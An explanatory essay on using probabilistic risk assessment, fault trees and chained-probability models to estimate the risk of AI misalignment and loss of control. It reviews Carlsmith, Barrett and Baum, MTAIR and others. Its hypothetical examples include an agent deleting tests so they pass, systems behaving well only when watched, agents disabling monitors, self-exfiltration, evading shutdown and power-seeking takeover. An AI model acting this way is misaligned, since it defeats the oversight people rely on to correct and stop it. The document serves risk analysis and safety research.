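# Applying Probabilistic Risk Assessment to AI Misalignment and Loss of Control

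## Probabilistic risk assessment and the idea of AI loss of control

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex technical system is to cause serious harm, and how bad that harm would be. An analyst lists the ways an accident could unfold, estimates the likelihood of each step and combines the estimates. The nuclear industry has relied on PRA since the 1970s, and aerospace and chemical engineers use it too. Researchers have more recently begun to apply it to AI, including the possibility that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and escapes their control.

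PRA exists because some accidents are too rare for past records to show how likely they are. A nuclear regulator, unlike a motor insurer, has to judge reactors that have never had a serious accident. The first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, came out four years before the accident at Three Mile Island and changed what engineers worried about. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how a small pipe break sometimes contributed more to the overall risk than the large break that designers had planned for.

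### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the subject the form that the NRC still uses. A risk analysis, they proposed, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does go wrong, how bad would it be? The answers make a table in which each row holds one scenario (s), its probability (p) and the damage it would do (x), and the risk is the whole table:

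R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. By that measure, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ten thousand deaths equals the certainty of one death, yet hardly anyone would treat the two alike. Siu and colleagues keep the three-part definition but concede that practitioners, including some at the NRC, often multiply anyway because a single number is easy to compare with a safety goal.

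A completed PRA table gives the probabilities of different outcomes but doesn't predict which one will happen. The most likely total of two fair dice is 7, but its probability is only about 0.17, so the next roll will probably be something else. Siu and colleagues use the dice to make the same point about reactors: if an accident follows a sequence the analysts rated unlikely, that alone does not show that they were wrong. For the same reason, one accident can hardly refute a PRA, and refuting one is even harder where there have been no accidents. The NRC considers PRA results alongside existing rules, safety margins and layers of defence.

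### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event, which disturbs normal operation, and works forward in time, branching at each barrier according to whether the barrier holds or fails. In the NRC's glossary entry *Event tree*, every path ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

Take a plant that loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years on average, so that the initiating event has a frequency of 0.1 a year. Two barriers stand between this event and damage to the fuel. The first is a pair of emergency generators, which fail together with probability 0.01. The second is a portable pump that the crew connects by hand, and this fails with probability 0.1. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

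| Path | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| A generator starts | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Both generators fail, the pump works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Both generators fail, the pump fails, fuel damage follows | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The frequencies of the three paths add up to the 0.1 that the tree began with. A frequency of 0.0001 a year corresponds to an average gap of 10,000 years between accidents, but Siu and colleagues call a gap of that length a theoretical concept. In practice, analysts use the frequency to calculate the chance of an accident within a given period. With a frequency λ and a period t, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The imaginary plant therefore has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of fuel damage in any given year, and about a 0.4% chance over forty years. A real nuclear PRA may contain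 thousands or even millions of sequences, and the analyst adds up the frequencies of all those that end in the same outcome.

Each probability after the first is conditional. The 0.1 for the pump is the chance that it fails given that the outside supply and both generators have already failed. If a flood knocked out the generators and also soaked the storeroom where the crew keeps the pump, 0.1 is far too low, even if the pump fails only one time in ten on an ordinary day.

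A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes and supplies the probabilities used in the event tree. It joins the causes with logical connectors, mainly AND and OR. The generators' figure of 0.01 could come from an AND, where the barrier fails only if generators A and B both fail to start. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail one time in a hundred. The pump's figure could come from an OR, where the barrier fails if the pump is broken (0.05) or the crew connects it wrongly (0.05), which gives 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025, or roughly 0.1.

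This result depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. Suppose instead that both draw on one fuel tank, and when one fails the other also fails half the time. The chance of losing both rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and the frequency of reactor fuel damage rises fivefold to 0.0005 a year, though neither generator has become less reliable. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the Reactor Safety Study had already shown how much such failures contribute to the risk.

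The NRC's *Fault tree* says to stop splitting a system into parts once failure data exist for them. This lets analysts estimate the rate of meltdowns, which are very rare, from records of more common failures, such as pumps that don't start. Siu and colleagues compare the results with a simpler estimate, the number of reactor accidents worldwide divided by the number of reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Simple counting gives between 0.0001 and 0.002 core damage accidents per reactor-year, while PRAs of individual US plants give between about 0.000004 and 0.0001. They prefer the PRAs because counting treats all reactors as alike and ignores decades of improvements. The objection is fair, though it comes from the regulator's own staff. The US record alone can't settle the matter, because one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from 0.00001 to 0.0008,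 a range that includes the typical PRA estimate of 0.00005.

### Frequency and degree of belief

Probability can mean a frequency, the share of repeated trials in which something happens, or a degree of belief, a number for how confident someone is given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick accept both meanings and link them with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They define "probability 0.632" as the confidence a person has, before drawing a coupon blindfolded, that its number will be 632 or lower. The same number can then describe someone's confidence about a horse race that takes place only once. Both meanings can apply to the same object, as in the example of a die that Paté-Cornell (2025) gives in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the outcome of the throw is uncertain, but if it may be loaded, the 1/6 is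 uncertain as well. Analysts call uncertainty about the outcome aleatory and uncertainty about the probability epistemic. An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe can only be a degree of belief because there are no past catastrophes to count, although some of its inputs, such as how often a model misbehaves in a test, may be frequencies.

A PRA can report this second layer of uncertainty by giving a spread of values instead of one. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5% chance of being below 0.000001 per year and a 5% chance of being above 0.0001. The median is 0.00001, but the mean is 0.000027 because the few high values pull it up. Two analysts with the same beliefs could therefore publish figures that differ nearly threefold, depending on whether they report the median or the mean.

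### Misalignment, scheming and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) is misaligned in a small way if a user asks it to make a program pass its tests and it deletes the tests. A system can be misaligned without being hostile or having a long-term plan.

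Scheming is a narrower term that describes a system covertly pursuing such goals and hiding its aims or abilities from the people who oversee it. A scheming system might behave well when it recognises a test and differently when it judges that nobody is checking. Most misaligned behaviour need not involve scheming, but scheming matters especially to a risk assessor because it makes evidence about the system's behaviour unreliable.

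Propensity is how readily a system tries to do a harmful thing in given conditions, while capability is whether it could do the thing if it tried. A model that could copy itself to an outside server but never tries to has the capability but a low propensity. Whether an attempt would succeed also depends on opportunity, meaning the system's access and the safeguards around it.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It can range from an agent that ignores a stop command for an hour to a change that nobody can ever reverse. In active loss of control, the system itself undermines oversight, for example by disabling a monitor, evading a shutdown or deceiving its supervisors. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions that they can no longer follow. A bank's staff might approve thousands of an AI system's lending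 decisions a day without being able to check its reasoning, until nobody at the bank could do the work without it. This can happen even if the system is not misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, places loss of control among "risks from malfunctions", next to unreliability and bias. That heading fits the active form better, because passive loss of control may occur even when every part works as its makers intended.

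Active loss of control can look much like the power plant example. The initiating event might be an agent's attempt to copy itself out of its company's servers, and the barriers might be a monitoring program and access restrictions. The likelihood of the attempt can be multiplied by the probability that each barrier fails, but whether the result means anything depends on the assumptions behind the calculation.

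### What the calculation takes for granted

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want to extend PRA to AI but acknowledge that this is difficult. They write that, for a traditional risk assessor, modeling a modern AI system resembles modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. PRA for hardware rests on five assumptions.

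Equipment in a nuclear plant, such as a generator that fails to start, does not choose to fail when the damage would be greatest. People appear in a nuclear PRA mainly as operators who make mistakes at rates that depend on training, procedures and working conditions. For opponents with plans of their own, such as insurgents, Paté-Cornell uses game analysis, which models each side's moves in response to the other's. A misaligned AI system may also choose when and how to act in response to the barriers in front of it.

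Analysts can also model the dependence between failures. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where an engineer can draw the generators, lines and breakers, see which rely on the same supply, and combine their known failure rates. But neural networks do not divide into such components, and a company may run many copies of one model that all share its flaws.

Probabilistic risk assessment assumes that failure rates stay constant over the period the analysis covers. In the appendix to their guide, Siu and colleagues list the conditions behind formulas like the one that gave 0.0001 a year: the process that produces events does not change over time, an event in one period does not affect the chance of an event in another, and a component is equally likely to fail each time it is needed. They add that the equations do not apply when these conditions fail. Reactors change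 over the years, so analysts treat the rates as constant only around the date of the study. Developers may retrain or replace an AI model within months, so its rates could be treated as constant only for a short time.

Core damage is a definite end state in reactor risk assessments. A 1990 NRC study of five plants defined it as beginning, for one type of reactor, when the cooling water fell to the top of the fuel and was not expected to be refilled, and for another type, when the water fell to two feet above the bottom of the fuel. Other studies used different thresholds, but two engineers looking at the same water level would agree on whether it was below a given threshold. There is no comparable measurement for when people have lost control of an AI system.

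Finally, probabilistic risk assessment relies on a nearly complete list of scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that the scenarios to fear were those that nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a row labelled "other" to the table. They argued that its frequency can be estimated because there is always one piece of evidence about it, which is that nothing of the kind has happened in all the years of operation so far. The longer the operating record, the stronger that evidence is. Experience has also filled gaps in the list. The Reactor Safety Study gave only a cursory treatment to the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, but later studies modelled fires in detail once engineers had absorbed its lessons. Advanced AI systems have a short operating record, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that such a system can find and exploit ways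 of failing that nobody had put on the list.

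## The case for fault trees and event trees of AI loss of control

Advocates of PRA for AI concede most of these difficulties. They argue that developers already judge, explicitly or not, whether the risk is acceptable each time they decide to train, release or withdraw a model. An assessor who draws a fault tree has to write that judgement down step by step, so critics can dispute a particular step.

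Wisakanto and colleagues reviewed the methods that developers and auditors use now, including benchmarks, audits and red teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses). They concluded that none of these methods traces how a model's abilities could lead, through its surroundings, to serious harm, and that the assumptions behind the tests often go unrecorded. For example, a model may have a dangerous ability that a red team failed to draw out. By contrast, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the literature on AI catastrophe gives structured accounts of how harm could come about, but these are hard to use for ranking safeguards or setting limits on risk.

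Advocates argue that a tree with estimates on its branches would let assessors compare two models on the same scales, or one model with and without a safeguard. The estimates also show which step contributes most to the risk. If a new test changes an estimate, the assessor can replace it and recalculate.

The general argument is older than today's AI models. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) argue that although losing control to a machine would be a novel kind of disaster, its causes would still be events and conditions involving people and the technology they build, as in other technological disasters. They see uncertainty about the numbers as a reason to quantify carefully rather than leave the numbers out.

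Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They argue that when the possible harm is vast, even a very rough estimate of a probability below 1% can justify action. That is a good reason to take a risk seriously, but an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of a hundred is less useful for choosing between two safeguards when one is twice as effective as the other.

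### What the assessor writes down

The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues consists of aspect-oriented hazard analysis, risk pathway modeling and uncertainty management. A spreadsheet guides assessors through all three. Before starting, they record the model's name and version, their access to it, the safeguards they assume are in place, and the period the estimate covers, such as one year or five.

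In the hazard analysis, the assessor works through a list of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories: what the system can do, what specialised knowledge it has, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor holds the others fixed and asks what harm would become possible if this one reached its highest plausible level. For situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, the assessor might ask whether a coding agent with much more of it could work out which of its actions a human reviews. More thorough versions of the assessment also cover pairs of aspects, because knowledge of computer security, for example, is more dangerous in a system with privileged access.

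The assessor looks for hazards of competence as well as incompetence. An incompetent system might misread an instruction and delete a database, while a competent agent might skilfully disable its monitor so that it can finish a task. Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards of competence to cause the greater harm, and they note that standard measures of accuracy and robustness are better at finding hazards of incompetence.

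Risk pathway modeling describes a hazard as a sequence of six elements. The right-hand column gives an invented example about an agent that maintains software for an electricity company.

| Element | What the assessor enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The ability, knowledge or access that the pathway starts from | The agent can change live software without approval |
| Source hazard | The first dangerous thing this makes possible | The agent switches off the program that monitors it |
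| Intermediate steps | What happens in between | Unreviewed changes spread to other machines |
| Propagation operators | How the risk spreads, grows or changes between steps | Many small faults accumulate |
| Terminal hazard | The last failure before the harm | The grid's control software stops working |
| Terminal aspect | The part of society that suffers | Infrastructure and institutions |

An assessor can build the sequence forward from the agent's abilities, as in an event tree, or backward from the blackout, as in a fault tree. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend doing both, because working backward can reveal causes that working forward would miss.

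The estimates come last. The framework splits a scenario into conditional steps, and Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple version:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose an assessor gives a 0.5 chance that the agent is able to switch off its monitor, a 0.01 chance that it does so within the year if it is able, and a 0.05 chance that a blackout follows. The product is 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. If the second probability could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, the result ranges from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 400. Anyone reading the record can see that the agent's willingness to act accounts for most of the uncertainty and that further testing should start there.

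The assessor enters a likelihood band instead of the exact product. The nine bands run from 1 in 10 or higher down to less than 1 in a trillion. Severity has six levels, measured in deaths, money and other kinds of damage. By deaths alone, the first level begins at one, the third at 700 and the fifth at 3.5 million. With each pair of ratings, the assessor records the steps of the pathway, the assumptions and the reasons for them, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change under a different key assumption. If a red team got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that result could be evidence for one step, provided the assessor explains why the test conditions resemble real use.

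When a team does the work, its members make separate estimates, discuss any large differences and keep the highest estimate they still consider justified. The spreadsheet converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects. This prevents an average from hiding a severe scenario, but it departs from nuclear practice, in which analysts add up the frequencies of all sequences that end in the same damage. A hundred scenarios with a 1 in 10,000 chance each would together have a chance of about 1 in 100, yet the report card would show the level for 1 in 10,000. Another table counts the scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

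### Where misalignment enters

Misalignment has no fixed place in this scheme. An assessor may encounter it when identifying hazards, where the list of aspects includes autonomy and "persistence of intent", and Wisakanto and colleagues name strategic deception as a hazard that arises inside the system. In the formula above, misalignment belongs in the middle term, as the chance that a capable system acts against its developers' wishes.

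Misalignment is also one of the propagation operators, the mechanisms by which a risk spreads or changes between steps. Three related operators cover systems that someone deliberately gives harmful goals, systems whose safeguards an outsider has removed, and systems in which an attempted correction creates new misalignment.

Treating misalignment as a mechanism is useful because the same misaligned goal can worsen many different pathways. But the assessor never has to estimate how likely the model is to be misaligned in the first place. Only some versions of the assessment have the assessor review the table of operators, and the version that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for standard use does not. An assessor using that version would have to bring up misalignment unprompted or find it through the aspects.

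Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings depend on judgement, may not be perfectly reproducible and are hard to validate for events that have never happened. When they published the framework in April 2025, the spreadsheet was an early test version and they had not yet published full case studies. They argue for a procedure and do not estimate the chance of losing control of any particular model.

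### Guarantees beside probabilities

A developer could follow such a procedure faithfully and still not know what to do with the result. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) addresses this problem and looks at how other dangerous industries use their risk models. It defines risk modeling as two activities that analysts should do together. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

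Touzet and colleagues argue that published work on AI usually offers either capability scores without scenarios or scenarios without estimates. Developers measure what a model can do, often because a test for it happens to exist, and report the score as if it described the risk. Touzet and colleagues treat such a score as an input to a risk model, since it leaves out who or what would use the ability, against which target and with what result. Scenarios without estimates are also inadequate, because nobody can weigh one against another. Building the scenario first also shows which steps depend on each other, which affects how their probabilities combine, as in the example of the generators sharing a fuel tank.

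They compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and find that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements. A deterministic requirement demands that a system withstand an event or rule it out, regardless of how likely the event is. They propose the same combination for AI, with guarantees against events that society finds unacceptable and probabilities for everything else. They sketch an arrangement in which regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing deployment. Policymakers would set the limits.

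Nobody can yet supply the guarantees. Engineers can prove things about a machine that they designed part by part, but developers produce today's AI models by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the output improves, and they have no blueprint of the result. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, analysts will have only probabilities for the worst events, presumably including loss of control, even though Touzet and colleagues consider probabilities insufficient for those events.

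### A fault tree without numbers

Anyone who wants those probabilities needs a tree to assign them to. In 2016, Barrett and Baum drew one for superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it could dominate the world, and then uses that power to cause a global catastrophe.

Six conditions feed the top of the tree through AND gates, so that the absence of any one prevents the catastrophe:

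- Superintelligence must be achievable through self-improvement.
- Somebody must build the seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it must fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals must fail.
- The AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

Below these conditions, the tree branches into more detailed causes. Goals can end up unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake, or an adversary interferes. Barrett and Baum add catch-all branches for causes they have not thought of, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. They also attach decisions to the tree, such as setting up review boards for risky research or funding safety work, with arrows to the events that each decision might make less likely. This makes the diagram partly an influence diagram (a graph that shows how decisions affect uncertain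 events).

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the branches because they thought that doing so properly would take much more research. They were also unsure of some of the logic. For example, they listed four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in before launch, but did not know whether any one would be enough or whether all four were necessary. They marked the connector "AND/OR?" and suggested that an analyst could assign a probability to each possibility.

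Suppose that each of the four measures fails half the time, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, about 6% of the time. If all four are necessary, safety fails about 94% of the time. A better estimate for any single measure would not resolve a disagreement of that size. This is perhaps the best evidence for the advocates' claim that a tree is useful before it contains any numbers, because the diagram shows that the disagreement is about how the measures combine.

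The tree also depends on choices that others might reject. Barrett and Baum assume, though they don't commit to the view, that a superintelligence able to dominate humanity is not in itself a catastrophe, so in their model people could lose control of their future without the top event occurring. The tree covers only an AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself, and it has no branch for many ordinary agents that escape supervision at the same time.

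### One in eight

A preprint posted in June 2026 puts numbers on a tree of this kind. It deserves caution because it was released before peer review. Its top event is the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, with a fault tree on the left leading to the top event and an event tree on the right leading from it to consequences. The preprint names six threats, gives each a starting probability, places two or three barriers in its way, and estimates how often each barrier fails.

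| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that each barrier fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment (an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals) | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Irreversible lock-in of the wrong values | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown mechanisms | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 2.2% |
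| Malicious use of an aligned AI | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 2.5% |

With the preprint's central values, the products add up to about 12.4%. The preprint also reports a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the total 1,000 times, each time drawing a random value for every input from a range. The median was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

About a fifth of the total comes from the last row, where people misuse an AI that does what they want. This is closer to the human-attacker scenarios in quantitative models of cyber misuse than to misalignment. Without that row, the central figure is about 10%.

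The authors drew the inputs from books, surveys, reports and web pages, and an appendix gives the reasoning for each. The 0.60 chance that confinement fails rests partly on informal experiments in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and often persuaded a human guard to let him out. The authors say they found no direct source for this range and many others, so they inferred the values. Several inputs draw on estimates of the whole risk, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 for catastrophe from unaligned AI, or on the premises that Joseph Carlsmith multiplied in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The preprint presents its agreement with expert estimates as a point in its favour, but this agreement is weak evidence because the inputs already include estimates of the same kind.

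The narrow interval is even less informative. It measures how much the total varies when the inputs vary within the paper's chosen ranges, and a million runs instead of 1,000 would leave it almost unchanged. The simulation also draws each input independently, so a high value for one threat usually offsets a low value for another. The same formula gives about 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and about 30% with every input at the top. The paper's sensitivity test varied only the six starting probabilities and produced a spread from 8.2% to 17.9%, much wider than the published interval.

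Independence is a doubtful assumption here because three of the six threats share a barrier, "scalable alignment techniques". If those techniques don't work, they presumably fail against all three. Setting that barrier's failure probability to 1 raises the total to about 20%. The paper does warn that linked failures could make the true risk higher than its figure.

The right-hand side of the bowtie has a plainer problem, because the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, even though the result is presented as the expected severity if control is lost. The preprint reports that severity as 1.85 out of 10 and concludes that safeguards would keep the average outcome fairly mild. Removing the 12.8% factor gives a severity of about 14, which exceeds the maximum because the formula also adds six consequences together as if each could contribute its full score.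 Readers can find the error because the preprint publishes its formula and every input, as advocates of the method ask assessors to do.

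## Chained-probability and Bayesian network models of AI catastrophe

Some of that preprint's inputs came from a simpler kind of model, which follows a single path to catastrophe. The analyst writes the path as a list of statements and multiplies their conditional probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used such a chain to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

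### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands what having power over people would let it do. Power helps with many goals, so such a system may seek power if its goals are wrong, even if nobody gave it that aim.

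| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the rows above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than systems that would not, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
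| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expected a fully safe system to be very hard to build but was unsure how hard it would be to build one that behaves safely in the situations it actually meets. A system might pretend to be safe in order to be deployed, but he thought this was a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for. On the fifth, he thought a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was very different from the end of human control. People might still contain the problem at that stage, though he thought the outlook would be dire.

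He added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit one of the premises, such as one caused by a dangerous system that someone builds out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new probabilities for the premises. Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80% would have been enough, and so would doubling that of the fifth. The first change would mean that safe systems are harder to build, and the second that people are worse at containing unsafe ones. A reader in 2026 who regards the first premise as certain and keeps his other estimates gets about 8%.

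Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. Low values for every premise gave an overall probability of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also reworked the argument as three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

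### From a chain to an influence diagram

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities with conditional probabilities on its links. Carlsmith's chain is one path through such a network. If each of six yes-or-no premises could depend on all the earlier ones, the full network would need 63 probabilities: one for the first premise, two for the second, four for the third and so on. Carlsmith needed only six because he followed the one case in which every premise is true. The extra percentage point or two is an allowance for catastrophes in the other cases.

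In 2023, members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project rebuilt the argument as an influence diagram in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating such models. The project had begun with a conceptual map of the disputed claims about advanced AI and how they relate. The Analytica version quantifies one part of that map. Each premise is a node, arrows show which quantities feed into which, and a user can adjust six sliders to see how the probability of catastrophe changes.

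The MTAIR model also includes probability estimates from several researchers whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median total was about 9%, but the totals varied enormously, and a few are missing because the reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown. The model can fit a probability distribution to the answers on each premise, then draw a value independently from each of the six distributions. Half of the resulting totals fall below 1%, and about a tenth exceed 15%.

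Another part of the diagram covers what forecasters call outside views, which judge an argument by how similar arguments have turned out instead of by its steps. Past predictions of extinction and of transformative technology have often been wrong, which lowers the estimate, but humans have displaced less intelligent species, which raises it. The user decides how much weight to give these considerations against the six premises. Unlike Barrett and Baum's tree, the MTAIR diagram has no decisions attached and ends with a probability of catastrophe.

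MTAIR's builders hoped that a shared model would make arguments about AI less polarised. They cited a dispute over decommissioning oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after analysts introduced a model of the options. That precedent is encouraging but not very close, because the parties were choosing what to do with platforms that already existed. MTAIR's builders also found that AI experts often give probabilities as far apart as 15% and 80%, a gap that is rare between two meteorologists forecasting rain for the same day.

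When the builders discussed the model at a workshop with research fellows, participants wanted to change much of its structure. Several proposed splitting the third premise into the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. As written, the premise can be true even if careful developers have aligned systems and reckless competitors do not. Anyone estimating the fourth premise must therefore average over worlds in which aligned systems help with defence, earlier accidents have provoked a strong response, or one system improves too fast for anyone to respond.

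Participants also thought "advanced capability" was too vague and wanted to replace it with measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which AI systems acquire these abilities could change the risk. A system that understands its situation before it can plan well might make clumsy attempts at manipulation that would serve as a warning. The trillion-dollar threshold also fitted some scenarios badly, because an AI system that gained power through persuasion and legitimate business might do no visible damage until it was in control. Some participants wanted the model to include catastrophes that involve no power-seeking system.

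Some of these changes would need new nodes, and others would need a different model. The MTAIR team planned to weigh several conflicting models against one another as if they were competing experts, but the 2023 version included only Carlsmith's in detail. The breadth of the original map made this hard. Arguments about AI risk use different definitions of AI systems, so a forecast of when AI will match humans at most tasks can't be used directly for Carlsmith's first premise.

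### Why the typical result is lower than the mean

Multiplying wide distributions lowers the median from about 9% to below 1%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) examines this effect. Bates, a health economist, wrote it for a prize that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered for essays that would change its estimates of AI risk. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's questions by assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), dropping the 2070 deadline, and separating an out-of-control AI from one that a person deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers to his six questions gives 18.7%.

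Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations. He picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which averages the forecasts on a logarithmic scale.

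The products cluster near zero because a high answer cannot offset a low one when probabilities are multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Adding steps makes at least one very low draw more likely.

The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products is about 9.7%, six times the headline figure. Independent draws change the shape of the distribution but not this mean, which follows a simple rule:

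E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

The mean of the product of two quantities equals the product of their means plus their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together and is zero when they are independent. Bates confirmed this when, at a reader's request, he multiplied the arithmetic means of the six answers and got 9.74%. Much of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore depends on the type of average. The 18.7% also depends on that choice, because Bates took the geometric mean of the answers to each question before multiplying.

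Critics argued that decisions should use the arithmetic mean. Suppose that a bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and that your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average and you should take it. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of less than 10%, at which you would refuse. Bates's own results lead to the same conclusion. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

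The method suited the question about aliens because that question is about the probability that there are no civilisations. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. By contrast, the probability of an AI catastrophe is already an average over the possibilities.

Bates replied that the distribution matters more than any average. If an electrician's faulty work gives some houses a 50% chance of fire each year and others have a 1% chance, a homeowner should find out who did the wiring before paying for insurance against an average risk. This is a good argument for research that would distinguish a high-risk world from a low-risk one, but we can't tell from the survey whether respondents had such worlds in mind. One person might say 50% because they think the outcome depends on chance events still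 to come. Another might say 50% because they think alignment is either nearly hopeless or nearly trivial but don't know which. Only the second person's uncertainty resembles the homeowner's, but both answers appear in the survey as 50%.

### When the uncertainties are linked

The mean of 9.7% also depends on the draws being independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone release a misaligned system and that nobody contain it. Each step has a 10% chance if alignment is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard, and the two cases are equally likely. Drawing the two probabilities independently gives products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, with a mean of 25% and a median of 9%. But the difficulty of alignment is the same for both steps, so the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the mean is 41%.

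An analyst can show this in a Bayesian network by adding a node for the difficulty of alignment with arrows to both steps. The 2023 MTAIR model did not represent such links between its estimates. Bates acknowledged in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and his survey contains signs of correlation. Five respondents gave one answer below 10%, two gave two such answers, two gave three, and one gave four. If low answers had been scattered at random, he would have expected about one person to give two. People who were optimistic about one step were often optimistic about others, but his method draws each answer separately, which breaks up those combinations. Preserving the correlations would raise the mean above 9.7%.

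The result also depended heavily on a few extreme answers. Removing them, as a reader suggested, raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates still found more low-risk than high-risk outcomes, but he accepted that he had overlooked an important limitation.

### Whether long chains give low answers

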